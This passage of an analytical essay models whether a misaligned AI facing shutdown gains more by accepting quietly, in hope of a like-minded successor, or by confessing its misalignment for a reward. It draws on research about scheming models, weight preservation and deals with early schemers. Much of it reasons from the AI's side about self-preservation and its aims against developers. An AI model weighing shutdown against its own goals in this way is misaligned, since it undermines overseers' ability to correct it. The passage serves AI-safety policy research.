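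Researchers working with larger models have found no transfer between different families. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tried to pass on a liking for cats, dogs or tigers between the OLMo and Qwen families, and failed in both directions. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a similar limit for a skill. A model got better at counting letters after training on a more capable copy's answers to unrelated instructions. A student built on a different model scored 9.5 per cent, against 9.3 per cent for its control, but reached 80.9 per cent when the researchers taught it the skill directly.

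The effect can be fragile even between copies. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a network and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained the whole network. It also tended to disappear when the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues produced transfer by training a whole network, so LoRA cannot be the full explanation, but their model was very small.

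Most of this evidence concerns preferences such as a favourite animal, which are very different from goals that a system would pursue for years. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, add that students sometimes acquire a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's, and the first agent may value a partly similar successor less. An agent could reasonably expect strong transfer to a later version of the same model, but it has much less reason to expect this if developers train a new model from scratch.

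### Combining the two cases

An agent may not know whether later goals will be random draws or products of the causes that shaped its own. It should then weight each case by its probability. Let c be the probability that shared causes are at work, s the chance of a like-minded successor if they are, and r the accumulated chance if goals are random draws. The overall chance is

c × s + (1 − c) × r

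With c at 10 per cent, s at 50 per cent and r at one in a million, the result is the commenter's 5 per cent. Raising r to 9.5 per cent increases the result to about 13.6 per cent.

To decide whether to accept, the agent has to make this calculation for both options. Suppose that an AI's admission of misalignment would lead its developers to change their methods, cutting s from 50 to 10 per cent. If c is 10 per cent and luck adds almost nothing, the chance of a successor is 5 per cent after acceptance and 1 per cent after an admission, the same figures used earlier. Acceptance therefore raises the chance by 4 percentage points. If c were 50 per cent, the increase would be 20 points.

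The agent can't learn much about c from its own goal. Suppose there are 10,000 possible goals and the agent has no idea which of them a consistent training process would favour. Then a process that always produces the same goal is no more likely than a random one to have produced the agent's goal. The agent would learn far more from the goal of one other agent that was trained separately. If it had given a consistent process a 10 per cent probability, a matching goal would raise that above 99.9 per cent, and a different goal would rule out a consistent process. Real training is probably neither perfectly consistent nor perfectly random, but the example shows why studies comparing separately trained models bear directly on the estimate.

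### What shutdown reveals

An agent's shutdown may be evidence about whether later agents will share its values. If developers retire every model after eighteen months, the agent learns nothing about later agents from its own retirement. But if they are shutting it down because they have discovered its goals and dislike them, they will probably try to avoid producing those goals again.

Suppose that s would be 60 per cent after a routine retirement and 5 per cent after such a discovery. An agent that considers the two explanations equally likely should put s at 32.5 per cent, and one that is 90 per cent sure of a discovery should put it at 10.5 per cent. The agent also has less to gain by accepting quietly after a discovery, since developers who already know its goals won't be reassured by its acceptance. A model would learn little about which explanation is true from Barnett's test if developers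 gave it to every model, but a threat directed at that model alone should lower its estimate of s much more.

### Varying the goals on purpose

Developers can try to make a later AI less likely to share a misaligned AI's goals, even if they never discover what those goals are. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* mainly proposes rewarding AIs for cooperating, but it also recommends making the initial goals of successive generations differ. Developers might do this by changing the architecture, the order of the training data or the random numbers that set the starting weights. They would still try to give every generation the same human-friendly goals by the end of training. If they failed with the next generation, its goals would differ from those of the present one, so a misaligned AI in the present generation would have less reason to hope that the next one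 succeeds.

According to the proposal, there may be no cheap method that works. A personal assistant may develop the goal of helping its user however developers vary its training, because the job requires it. Varying the training is more promising if a system's eventual goal depends on what it happens to learn early on.

A small difference in training can sometimes change the goal an agent learns. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, and often ignored the coin when the researchers moved it. Another agent trained on the same levels would probably have learned the same thing, but placing the coin at random in a couple of per cent of the training levels largely corrected the behaviour.

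For language models, changing the starting weights and the data order is easy. In experiments by Tang and colleagues on traits passing from teacher models to student models, doing so cut the typical rise among affected students from 35 points to less than one. But a goal that arises from the text all models learn from, rather than from a teacher, could survive both changes. Larger changes to the data or the training method might remove such a goal, but they are harder to make and could introduce new faults.

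A secret policy of varying goals would reduce the chance that a later agent shares the AI's values, but it would not change the AI's decision because the AI would not know about it. A public commitment to vary goals could affect both the chance and the decision if the AI believed it.

### Stored weights

A company that keeps a retired model's weights can run the same model again. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models it uses significantly in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. Because its weights are the same, a revived model would have the old one's values without any coincidence or shared cause, although its preferences might still vary with the task.

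Let w be the chance that somebody runs the stored model again in circumstances where it can pursue its aims. This may be far smaller than the chance that somebody runs it at all, since a historian who questions an old model for an afternoon does little for its goals. If another like-minded successor arises independently with probability p, the chance of at least one of the two is

1 − (1 − w) × (1 − p)

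With w at 10 per cent and p at 5 per cent, this comes to 14.5 per cent.

If the company keeps the weights whatever the agent does, the higher figure does not strengthen the case for acceptance, and it slightly weakens the case for an agent that needs only one success. When the chance of another successor is 5 per cent after acceptance and 1 per cent otherwise, storage raises the totals to 14.5 and 10.9 per cent, so accepting gains 3.6 percentage points instead of 4. Storage would favour acceptance if developers kept the weights only of models that accepted. Barnett's test requires developers to say truthfully that they are about to delete every copy, which a company that has promised to keep a model's weights can't do.

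### Hamilton's rule

Some animals die for others that carry on their genes. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton published a condition for when natural selection favours such sacrifices, now known as Hamilton's rule:

relatedness × benefit > cost

The cost is the number of offspring the helper loses, and the benefit is the number of extra offspring the recipients gain. Relatedness is normally one half between full siblings and one eighth between first cousins. Selection can therefore favour an animal that gives up two future offspring by dying for its full siblings if they raise more than four extra young as a result. First cousins would have to raise more than sixteen extra young.

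Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is to carry the helper's genes than an average member of the population. A stranger may carry a particular gene because it is common, but the average relatedness between strangers is zero, so Hamilton's rule gives no reason to die for them. A later agent with randomly drawn goals is like a stranger in this respect. Relatives are more likely to share genes because a parent passes on each of its two copies of a gene with a probability of one half. The worker ants mentioned in the LessWrong discussion are even more closely related to their sisters, with a relatedness of three quarters if their mother mated only once.

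An agent with long-term aims does not have to value successors exactly as relatives are weighted in Hamilton's rule. A gene spreads by becoming more common than its rivals, so helping an average stranger does nothing for it. A doctor who wants to rid a region of malaria can value any successor who shares her aim, even by pure luck. But natural selection acts on a tendency over many generations, while an agent decides only once whether to accept death and may have little idea how closely later agents will resemble it.

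Shared training might make AI systems related, as shared descent does animals, but nobody has established a figure for that relatedness comparable to the one half between siblings. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models prefer AIs that resemble them. They described outcomes in which an AI produced others that resembled it to varying degrees, and scored each outcome by multiplying relatedness by reproductive benefit. The models' utilities correlated moderately with these scores, above 50 per cent in some models. The researchers call this work preliminary, and a model's preference for AIs like itself is not evidence that developers will build them.

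## What a like-minded successor is worth

In the running example, a like-minded successor was worth 100 units to the agent. That figure suits a successor that is certain to gain power and wants exactly what the first agent wanted. Many successors would fall short of this. One might spend its whole existence sorting invoices, and another might gain great power and use it for aims that the first agent only half shares. The agent should therefore break U, the worth of a successor, into three parts:

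U = m × k × F

The expected value of a like-minded successor to the agent is U = F × m × k, where F is the value the agent puts on the complete success of its aims, m is the chance that such a successor gains the means to pursue them, and k is the share of F that the successor would then achieve. If F is 100, m is 0.2 and k is 0.5, U is 10, compared with 100 for complete success.

Lowering U from 100 to 10 reverses the earlier result. Accepting shutdown raises the chance of a successor from 1 to 5 per cent, but that increase is now worth 0.4 units instead of 4. The present option, with an even chance of yielding 5 units, is still worth 2.5, so the agent should now take it. Accepting shutdown would be better only if U were above 62.5. If successors have a 20 per cent chance of gaining the means, even one with identical aims is worth at most 20.

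The agent has to estimate k for the successors that gain the means, because they may differ from the rest. Suppose half of all like-minded successors are close matches that would achieve 90 per cent of F, and half are distant matches that would achieve only 10 per cent. If close matches have a 10 per cent chance of gaining the means and distant matches have a 30 per cent chance, the average chance is still 0.2 and the average share of F is still 0.5. But three-quarters of the successors that gain the means are distant matches, so U is 6 instead of 10. A misaligned AI might expect this pattern if its developers look for unwanted aims and withhold power from the systems that show them most clearly.

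It must also avoid counting m twice. Some earlier estimates, such as the chance that somebody runs a stored model in circumstances where it can pursue its aims, already include m.

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, similarly splits the value of humanity's future into the chance of avoiding a catastrophe and the quality of the future if humanity avoids one. If the chance is 80 per cent and the quality is 10 per cent of the best achievable, removing all risk of catastrophe adds 2 per cent of the best achievable value, while perfecting the future adds 72 per cent. The lower factor leaves more room for improvement. In the successor example the lower factor is m, so certainty of gaining the means would raise U from 10 to 50, while a perfect match of aims would raise it only to 20.

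### How far partly shared aims go

A gamble can define the share k exactly. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) calls one future more than twice as good as another if a 50% chance of the first, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guarantee of the second. An agent can compare successors in the same way. Suppose it is indifferent between a guaranteed successor that partly shares its values and a 50% chance of one that fully shares them, with no successor otherwise. Then k is 0.5 for the partly similar successor. Both successors must have the means to act, or the result will depend on m as well as k.

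Counting shared aims would be easier, but it can give a very different answer. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) imagines a mind that has almost every human value but lacks our dislike of repetition. It might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another mind might enjoy the feeling of making discoveries without caring whether it had made any. He would welcome a future full of strange beings whose lives he could never understand, but he expects one only if the future inherits human values in detail. Otherwise, he thinks it will contain "almost nothing of worth".

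Yudkowsky claims that more than one omission would be this destructive, but not that every omission would. His examples are good evidence that a near-complete match in values can be worth very little, but weaker evidence about how often this would happen. He says a full defence would draw on most of his earlier blog posts.

Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a simple model of how one flaw could do so much damage. In it, the value of a future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Their figures fit a version with five factors, in which each factor averages 0.5 but the average future is worth only about 0.03. The best one in a thousand futures are worth about 0.48 or more.

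If an agent has ten equally important aims whose values add up, a successor that fully achieves nine of them and achieves none of the tenth has a k of 0.9. If the values multiply, its k is zero. A successor that achieves 90 per cent of every aim also has a k of 0.9 if the values add up, but only about 0.35 if they multiply.

Not every agent's values multiply. An AI that wants only paperclips loses nothing if its successor can't get bored, since the successor can make paperclips just as well. But a small change can do harm even when the goal is simple. *Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) defines fragility as the tendency of slightly different value systems to lead in importantly different directions when pursued as far as possible.

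Suppose the paperclip-maker's successor wants as many paperclips and staples as possible, and values a paperclip and a staple equally. If a staple takes less wire, the successor will make only staples once it controls the wire supply. It shares the first agent's aim in a sense, but its k is zero. If it instead valued each additional paperclip or staple less than the last, it would make some of both, and k might be close to a half. Two successors with the same list of aims can therefore be worth very different amounts.

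*On the fragility of values* defends mixed aims of this kind. It describes human values as fragile while somebody is trying to define them, but reasonably robust once fully spelled out. A world run by an agent that maximised human values together with some other goal would then still be good, as long as the amount at stake between the two was small on the scale of human values. The staples don't meet this condition, because the successor can gain as much from them as from paperclips.

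According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, it is difficult for a successor to satisfy an agent whose values grow in proportion to the resources used. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal civilisation in only one of them would achieve one part in 20 billion of what is possible. The successor would also have to use nearly all the available resources in one of the few best ways. An agent with a low upper limit on what it values is often easier to satisfy, because even a wasteful successor may get close to that limit. The exception is an agent that counts harms separately and does not let further goods cancel them, since a successor that did a little harm on a very large scale could then undo most of the good.

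This complicates the case for an ambitious agent accepting death or shutdown. Its ambition makes F very large compared with a modest V, but may also make k very small. If F is 10,000, m is 0.2 and k is 0.001, U is only 2.

### Estimates for other inheritors

Some writers have tried to estimate k for humanity, asking how much of what humans value would survive if someone else inherited the future. In "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered handing the world to an unaligned AI, meaning one that is not trying to do what humans want. He called such an AI a good successor if he would prefer this to a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If extinction counts as zero, a good successor must be worth more than 90 per cent as much as an aligned AI.

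Christiano guessed that the good that unaligned AIs did by pursuing their own goals might make up for 25 per cent of the expected value that humans would lose by building them. He added that more thought could lower this figure to zero or raise it above 90 per cent. He wrote that people who expect to be happy for their AI descendants tend to picture them as children, but could just as well picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit. He thought both pictures were inaccurate.

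He also doubted that a successor with unwelcome aims would produce much value by accident, since nobody would be optimising for it. A reader of *On the fragility of values* pointed out that people today produce a great deal of carbon dioxide without trying to. Both can be right, because by-products may be plentiful and still be a tiny share of what deliberate effort could achieve, and k measures that share.

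Christiano's case for welcoming some unaligned successors relies partly on the golden rule. He imagined that every civilisation, to avoid a 10 per cent risk of extinction, evolved another civilisation in a simulation and gave it control. Each would lose its own world and gain one elsewhere. A selfish civilisation could accept a new world and still keep its old one, so each civilisation would first test whether the simulated one would hand over control in the same position. A successor with different aims would then be worth something, because agents that welcome such successors can also be given control elsewhere.

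Under causal decision theory, handing over control here doesn't cause anyone elsewhere to do the same. Christiano replied that even a causal reasoner might be inside the simulation, taking the test. He called the scheme insane and hopelessly impractical as a way to build AI. An agent facing shutdown would need some reason to think its own choice was part of such an exchange before adding anything to U.

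In a later forum exchange, one participant put a future under aliens at 50 to 90 per cent of the value of a future under human control, but a future under AIs that had seized power at only 10 to 30 per cent. They argued that a successful takeover would be strong evidence that the developers had failed to give the AIs desirable values. Another participant found the preference for aliens bizarre, because AIs learn from human data and people will at least try to align them. But this participant valued unaligned AIs built immediately at only 15 per cent of aligned ones. This participant valued aligned AIs built after a century's delay at 50 per cent, because much of what they value, such as the people and communities that exist now, will have gone by then.

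Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from the same "Better Futures" series as the two essays by MacAskill and Moorhouse, estimates that if humanity survives, the expected value of its future is 5 to 10 per cent of the best it could achieve. MacAskill had earlier put this below 1 per cent.

| Who inherits the future | Estimated value | What counts as 100 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Aliens | 50–90% | Human control |
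| AIs that seize power | 10–30% | Human control |
| Unaligned AIs built now | 15% | Aligned AIs built now |
| Unaligned AIs built in 100 years | 25% | Aligned AIs built now |
| Aligned AIs built in 100 years | 50% | Aligned AIs built now |
| Humanity, if it survives | 5–10% | The best achievable future |

The estimates use different baselines. For example, if human control would achieve only 5 to 10 per cent of the best future, then AIs worth 20 per cent as much as human control would achieve 1 to 2 per cent of it. The figures are also very rough. The participant who compared AIs with aliens had spent about a day on the question, and the other had not thought much about the exact numbers. Even the highest estimate in the table, 90 per cent, would give a U of only 18 if the successor had a 20 per cent chance of gaining the means and full success was worth 100.

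*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* gives a reason to distrust low estimates. It suggests that they often come from a stereotype, the AI that wants only paperclips, and from the assumption that AIs will have random or alien preferences unless people make extraordinary efforts to prevent it. It supports this with an informal Twitter poll. Studies of current language models also count against the assumption of random preferences, since they found broadly similar preferences in models from different companies. This may raise a human's estimate of k. It gives an AI with an unusual goal much less reason to raise its own estimate, since a successor with ordinary human values might achieve almost none of that goal.

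A successor whose values start out close to the agent's may later diverge. Forethought compares people's moral views with two walkers who leave the same spot in slightly different directions and are still close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. People now agree on the value of health and wealth largely because these help with almost any aim. A society with far more power could pursue pleasure alone, or preference satisfaction alone, and the two results might have little in common. An agent that judges a successor by its first opinions may therefore overestimate k if the successor will have a long time to reflect.

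However, a successor can be worth something without defeating its rivals if it can compromise with them. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes a dispute between people who want to end the suffering of wild animals and deep ecologists who want to preserve nature. If each side had an even chance of complete victory, worth 100, each could expect 50. They do better by agreeing to remove the suffering animals that the ecologists care about least, which gives each side about 60 for certain. In the running example, a successor had a 20 per cent chance of gaining the means and would then achieve half of F, so U was 10. A compromise with its rivals that secured 15 per cent of F for certain would raise U to 15.

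A future worth only a small fraction of the best possible one may still be very good. Fin Moorhouse warned in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026) against picturing a future worth one ten-thousandth of the best as barren. An agent deciding whether to accept death or shutdown has to compare the value of such a future with V, the value of the present option.

### Similar values and rival wishes

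All these estimates concern impersonal aims, which anybody's success can satisfy. Self-regarding aims, which Guive called indexical, can bring agents into conflict even when their values are much alike. Immanuel Kant recalled a pledge attributed to King Francis I of France, who said of his rival, the emperor Charles V, that he wanted what his brother Charles wanted. They fought because each wanted Milan for himself.

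Two agents may both want to survive, but one agent's survival does not satisfy the other's wish. An agent whose only aim is its own survival should therefore set U at zero, however many later agents also want to live. U could be negative for an agent that wants to outdo everyone else, since a later agent with the same ambition would be a competitor.

Surveys of AI preferences can hide whether two models value the same outcome or each value a similar outcome for itself. In the study by Mazeika and colleagues, one possible outcome was that the model received a pet parrot. Two models might rank that outcome equally high, but each would be ranking a parrot of its own. Agreement about outcomes that involve the model itself gives neither model a reason to value the other's success. Agreement about how many human lives to save could give them a reason, because both would be ranking the same outcome.

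Most people have aims of both kinds, and some AI systems may too. A scientist may want somebody to cure a disease and also want to be the one who does it. Her successor can satisfy the first wish but not the second. So she should count the cure in F, but count the value of curing the disease herself only in V, and only if the present option would let her do it.

### Would a duplicate be enough?

An agent that wants to survive might still take comfort in a successor enough like itself. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument for this in "Reasons and Persons" (1984). He imagined that surgeons divide his brain and transplant each half into a different body. Both people who wake up have his memories and character. He can't be identical to both, since they are two different people, and nothing makes him one of them rather than the other. But if only one transplant had worked,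 he would have survived, and Parfit did not see how a second success could amount to failure. He concluded that identity is not what matters in survival.

Parfit thought that psychological connectedness and continuity are what matter. Two people at different times are connected by direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an intention, and continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connections. In his view, these links matter whatever causes them, even if the cause is a teleporter like the one discussed on LessWrong, which leaves only a duplicate of the traveller.

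On Parfit's view, preserving what matters in survival still requires a causal connection between the earlier agent and the later one. A later agent that happens to share the first one's aims does not remember its experiences, carry out its intentions or get its character from it. The match therefore does not preserve what matters in the first agent's survival, although it may be very good for the first agent's impersonal aims. Similar training would not change this, because two agents can get their values from the same process without either continuing the other. A stored model that somebody runs again comes closer to preserving what matters, since it keeps what the original learned in training, though it may lack any record of what the original did afterwards.

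Even an agent that fully agrees with Parfit gains little from a duplicate that is unlikely to exist. Suppose it values its own survival at 4 units and thinks a duplicate would preserve all of that value. If accepting death or shutdown raises the chance of a duplicate by 4 percentage points, the agent gains 0.16 units. But it gives up 2 units if its present option would give it an even chance of surviving.

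Mark Johnston objected in "Human Concerns without Superlative Selves" (1997) that Parfit generalized too far from the strange case of a person dividing. It may be reasonable in that case to care about both of the resulting people as one would care about oneself, but that doesn't make identity unimportant in ordinary cases, where there is a plain fact about who survives. An agent persuaded by Johnston could accept Parfit's verdict on division and still regard being destroyed and replaced by a duplicate as death. The duplicate would then matter to the agent only for what it did to advance the agent's impersonal aims.

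### Why people care who comes after them

Samuel Scheffler, in "Death and the Afterlife" (2013), argued that people already depend on successors more than they realise. He used "the afterlife" to mean the lives of other people after one's own death. He asked readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. In a second case, humanity has become infertile and will die out, though nobody dies early.

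Scheffler conjectured that many people in these worlds would lose interest in what they were doing. The effect would be clearest in projects like cancer research, which may not succeed for generations, but he thought it might extend to art and scholarship. One reason is that valuing something normally includes wanting it to last. He argued that because people carry on confidently even though they know they will die, the survival of strangers matters more to them, in some respects, than their own.

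If he is right, many human aims are impersonal enough for a successor to satisfy, even if its values only roughly match ours. We don't expect the people of 2300 to share all our opinions. Seana Shiffrin, in a commentary published with Scheffler's lectures, asked whether people want later generations to preserve the particular things they value or to continue valuing things at all. An agent that mainly wanted its successors to continue valuing things would have a higher k for many of them, including some whose tastes it disliked.

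But Scheffler compared a world that has successors with one that has none. An agent deciding whether to accept death usually faces a smaller difference. A cancer researcher might despair if nobody could continue her work, but care only a little about adding one more researcher to a field of thousands. Her despair in the first case is a poor guide to the value of U in the second.

Harry Frankfurt, another commentator, disputed the conjecture itself. He thought many activities, such as listening to music, enjoying a friendship or relieving somebody's pain, would keep their value even if nobody came after us. An agent that could continue such activities by taking the present option should include their value in V, because that value doesn't depend on a successor.

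## Bargaining instead of accepting in silence

Barnett thought that an AI facing deletion would clearly do better to admit that it is misaligned and get something in return. Admitting this changes three terms in the condition for acceptance, (p_a − p_b) × U > q × V. V becomes the reward for admitting it, which an AI that keeps quiet doesn't get, and q becomes the probability that the humans keep their word. The chance of a like-minded successor, p_b, also falls if developers change their methods after learning what those methods produced.

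Developers can change their methods whether or not they keep their side of the bargain. An AI that they cheat therefore loses most of its hope that a future agent will share its values, and gets nothing in return.

### The break-even probability

Silence and admission are equally good when the two sides of the condition are equal, which happens when

q = (p_a − p_b) × U / V

The AI should take the deal if it expects to gain more from it than from staying silent. In the running example, silence raises the chance of a successor from 1 to 5 per cent, which is worth 4 units to the AI. A reward of 5 units is therefore worth taking only if the humans are more than 80 per cent likely to deliver it, while a reward of 20 units is worth taking if that chance is more than 20 per cent. A reward of 3 units is not enough even if the humans are certain to deliver it.

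| Reward (V) | Break-even q with U = 100 | Break-even q with U = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

U was 10 in the earlier case of a successor that may never gain power and only partly shares the AI's aims. At that value, the AI should take a reward of 5 even if it thinks the humans break nine promises out of ten. Barnett's advice looks much better if the AI doesn't assume that its successor will be both powerful and exactly like itself.

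The humans can improve an offer without raising the reward. If a deal included storing the AI's weights, and this raised p_b to 3 per cent, the break-even probabilities in the middle column would halve, to 40 per cent for the reward of 5 and 10 per cent for the reward of 20. Raising the reward can backfire, because an implausibly high offer is harder to believe, as Redwood Research points out. An AI that sees a 90 per cent chance of receiving a promised 5 units and a 15 per cent chance of receiving a promised 20 should accept the first offer, worth 4.5, and refuse the second, worth 3.

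A reader of Guive's essay objected that developers could reward an admission without deleting anything. Another answered that Guive asks only for a credible threat, and that the AI's response determines whether the developers carry it out. The threat does reduce the reward needed to get an admission. Suppose that an AI left running would have a 3 per cent chance of achieving something worth 100 units by itself, and that an admission would end that chance. Without the threat, silence is worth 7 units to the AI instead of 4. A reward of 5 units would then not be enough even if it were certain, and a reward of 20 would need a 35 per cent chance of being given.

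### Why a weak AI might want a deal

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) argues in detail for bargaining with AIs that are too weak to achieve their aims alone. These early schemers have at most a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future, including through a loyal successor.

The essay imagines a misaligned AI that has automated software engineering at its company by March 2028 but knows it could not seize power. Its developers never learn its aims. In December the company starts using a more capable model, which is also misaligned and eventually takes over. If the developers had made a deal with the first AI, it might have warned them in time. The first AI would probably have gained from the deal too, because the takeover helps it only if the second AI shares its aims or chooses to reward it.

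Redwood Research doubts that an early schemer can count on a reward, because an AI that doesn't exist yet can't agree to any terms. Its essay compares the schemer to someone who betrays a besieged city in the hope that the conquering army will reward them, and notes that such traitors have not always fared well. One participant in the LessWrong debate expected later AIs to be better than humans at rewarding their helpers, because humans are bad at coordinating and keeping promises. Barnett replied that if AIs can make such promises credible, humans and AIs should also be able to trade with each other. Humans also have the advantage of being able to negotiate with the AI now.

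AIs are not legal persons and can't enforce a contract, so Redwood Research suggests that the company donate the payment to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. The AI might ask them to buy computing time so it can reflect on its values, support a cause it favours or invest the money. In return, it would demonstrate its misalignment, give honest advice or do its best work on safety research. The foundation would hold most of the money until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had done what it promised. This delay wouldn't suit an impatient AI, and the arrangement would suit an AI facing deletion only if the deal kept it in existence or the foundation could pursue its aims without it.

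There may be little time for such deals. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* (Pan, 2026) warns that if AI progress is very fast, developers may go almost directly from having AIs they can control without paying them to having AIs that would reject any payment the developers could afford. Pan is less than 80 per cent confident that there will be a large and clearly recognisable range of terms that both sides would accept.

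### Diminishing returns and the price of a deal

How much humans must offer an AI to make a deal depends on how its utility rises with resources. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers an AI that has an even chance of gaining control of the universe if it refuses to cooperate. If the AI values every extra paperclip as much as the last, its utility rises in proportion to its resources, and humans would have to offer it more than half the universe. If it thought they were only 51 per cent likely to keep their word, they would have to offer about 98 per cent.

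An AI with quickly diminishing returns demands far less. Forethought's main example has the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. The first $100 raises its utility from 0 to 0.63, the next $100 adds only 0.23, and even the whole universe can't raise it above 1. At 51 per cent trust, this AI would cooperate for about $394, which Forethought converts into a wage of about 10 cents a day. At 90 per cent trust, about $81 would be enough. But if it thought payment less likely than its own success, no offer would be enough, and the same is true of the AI with proportional utility.

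An AI that has no realistic chance of taking control, and hopes only for a like-minded successor, has less to give up. Suppose the successor would control everything and use it exactly as the first AI wanted. In the running example, the whole universe is then worth 100 units, and an AI with 80 per cent trust needs a reward worth at least 5 units. That is a twentieth of the universe if the AI's utility is proportional to resources, and about $5 for Forethought's AI.

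Forethought also describes an AI whose returns diminish 10,000 times more slowly. It would want about $3.94 million at 51 per cent trust to give up an even chance of control, and just over $50,000 at 80 per cent trust to give up its hope of a successor. A company could afford either sum if the AI's work or its admission were valuable enough.

No company can offer an AI a twentieth of the universe. Redwood Research argues that even AIs whose utility is proportional to their resources may be worth bargaining with, since their own prospects are poor and their help could greatly reduce the danger from later AIs. Pan replies that the future humans who would have to hand over the resources don't exist yet and so can't negotiate, and that people alive today have no authority to commit them. An AI with proportional utility might accept a smaller share if it thought a successor was unlikely to gain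 power, but someone would still have to be able to promise it.

Some AIs may have modest demands without any special training. Redwood Research's examples are an AI that cares about its own well-being in a way that is easy to satisfy, and one that cares about a near-term cause such as animal welfare. Forethought proposes training AIs to have diminishing returns, partly by offering them small gambles and rewarding cautious choices. Developers can't safely give an AI a real opportunity to seize power during training, so the caution would have to carry over from small gambles to enormous ones. Forethought reports that in initial experiments on language models, it carried over substantially but imperfectly. A model's response to an enormous gamble in an experiment is weaker evidence than its response to a real opportunity would be.

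Training can also make an AI too cautious. Forethought points out that such an AI might choose a 99 per cent chance of stealing $10 over a 51 per cent chance of getting $394 by cooperating.

### Preferences that cost little to satisfy

Developers may be able to easily give some AIs what they want. For example, if an AI wants a grader to give its work a high score, developers could arrange this without changing the model they deploy. A 2026 proposal would have developers routinely satisfy such preferences unless they caught the AI undermining their control, and stop if the policy made the AI much less useful or more ambitious. Hunger is similar, since most people satisfy it without harming anyone but might steal if they had no honest way to eat.

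Developers would find out how much is enough by offering the AI choices between a guaranteed modest outcome and a gamble on the outcome it likes best. Once it reliably preferred the guarantee, they would know what to provide in ordinary use.

An AI that wants only high scores for itself has a U of zero, so it should take any deal that offers it some chance of a higher score. The case is harder if nine-tenths of an AI's motivation is easy to satisfy and the rest is a wish for long-term power. Once the easy part is satisfied, the wish for power may guide most of what the AI does. If the AI's hope for a successor comes from that wish, high scores will not reduce the hope.

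Routine generosity also leaves developers with less to bargain with. If an AI gets what it wants whether or not it admits to being misaligned, developers can't offer that as a reward for admitting it. Pan raises this problem, but also suggests that it may be wrong to withhold something an AI wants when providing it takes almost no resources.

### Whether the humans would pay

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) finds in a formal model that halting an AI is a loss to both sides, and that a credible promise would avoid that loss. But an AI has unusual reasons to doubt a promise. Its developers control most of what it sees and can train false beliefs into it, and researchers routinely test models on invented situations. Under Barnett's deal, the developers might also get the AI's admission before they had to pay for it. If a false promise would convince the AI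 as well as a true one, the developers could save money by lying, and an AI that understood this should assign q a low value.

*Being honest with AIs* (Finnveden, 2025) suggests that companies adopt a policy of never deceiving AIs about deals. It also suggests that they reserve a string of text for honest messages and stop outsiders from using it. Finally, they could promise to compensate any AI that helps them to its own disadvantage, even if they were deceiving it at the time. They would have to cap this compensation, since they could not fully compensate an AI for giving up an 80 per cent chance of taking over the world. If companies made these commitments publicly, later models would learn from discussions of them, which might be hard to fake.

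Researchers have a mixed record so far of dealing honestly with models. Finnveden criticises an experiment in the "Sleeper Agents" study in which researchers put a model in a situation much like a deal and did not follow through when it confessed. Ryan Greenblatt offered Anthropic's model Claude a deal for revealing its misalignment and kept the main commitments, but the original prompt contained false statements about how Anthropic trained its models.

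Pan prefers payments that the AI can check immediately and nobody can reverse. Money in an account may not qualify, because an AI with no legal right to property can't stop people from taking it back. A completed donation to a cause the AI favours would be harder to reverse, and would suit an AI that expected to be gone soon. If the AI could verify the donation, q would be close to 1.

An AI will find it difficult to verify a deal if it can't rule out that everything it sees is false. Pan argues that it should mostly ignore this possibility when deciding what to do, because if it were completely deceived, it could do little to improve its situation. It still has to consider whether the developers are lying about this particular deal. An AI that does research inside an AI company might know how hard it would be to fake the evidence for an offer. That knowledge helps only if developers produce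 evidence that would cost more to fake than the deal would cost to honour.

Even discussing an offer can leave the AI worse off. If it asks about the terms and then refuses, the humans may conclude that it is misaligned and change their methods. The AI would then have less chance of a successor that shares its values, and it would get no reward. Pan suggests instructing every AI, including aligned ones, to negotiate as if it were misaligned. At the end, each AI would say that it was aligned unless it was misaligned and wanted the deal. The humans would then learn little from a refusal.

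### Feigned misalignment

A reward for admitting misalignment gives honest AIs a reason to claim to be misaligned. Some might do so without wanting the reward. Redwood Research warns that models trained on reports of earlier deals might claim to be misaligned even if they had never schemed and had nothing useful to reveal.

False confessions would make true ones less informative. Suppose that one AI in ten is a schemer and that nine out of ten schemers take the deal. If one in five non-schemers also takes it, only a third of the AIs that confess are schemers. If developers ask for evidence, and this cuts false confessions to one in fifty non-schemers, that share rises to 83 per cent.

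Redwood Research would pay only AIs that are scheming and able to help. But a real schemer may be unable to prove that it is scheming, and an AI that expects this will think payment less likely. A reader of Redwood Research's essay suggested paying something for an admission and more for compelling evidence. The smaller payment would still tempt some honest AIs to make false admissions, but developers could keep it low, at least for AIs with quickly diminishing returns.

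Forethought is less worried about the cost of paying aligned AIs, since these AIs would probably spend the money on things their developers value. False confessions would therefore cost developers less, but would still mislead them about how often their training produces schemers.

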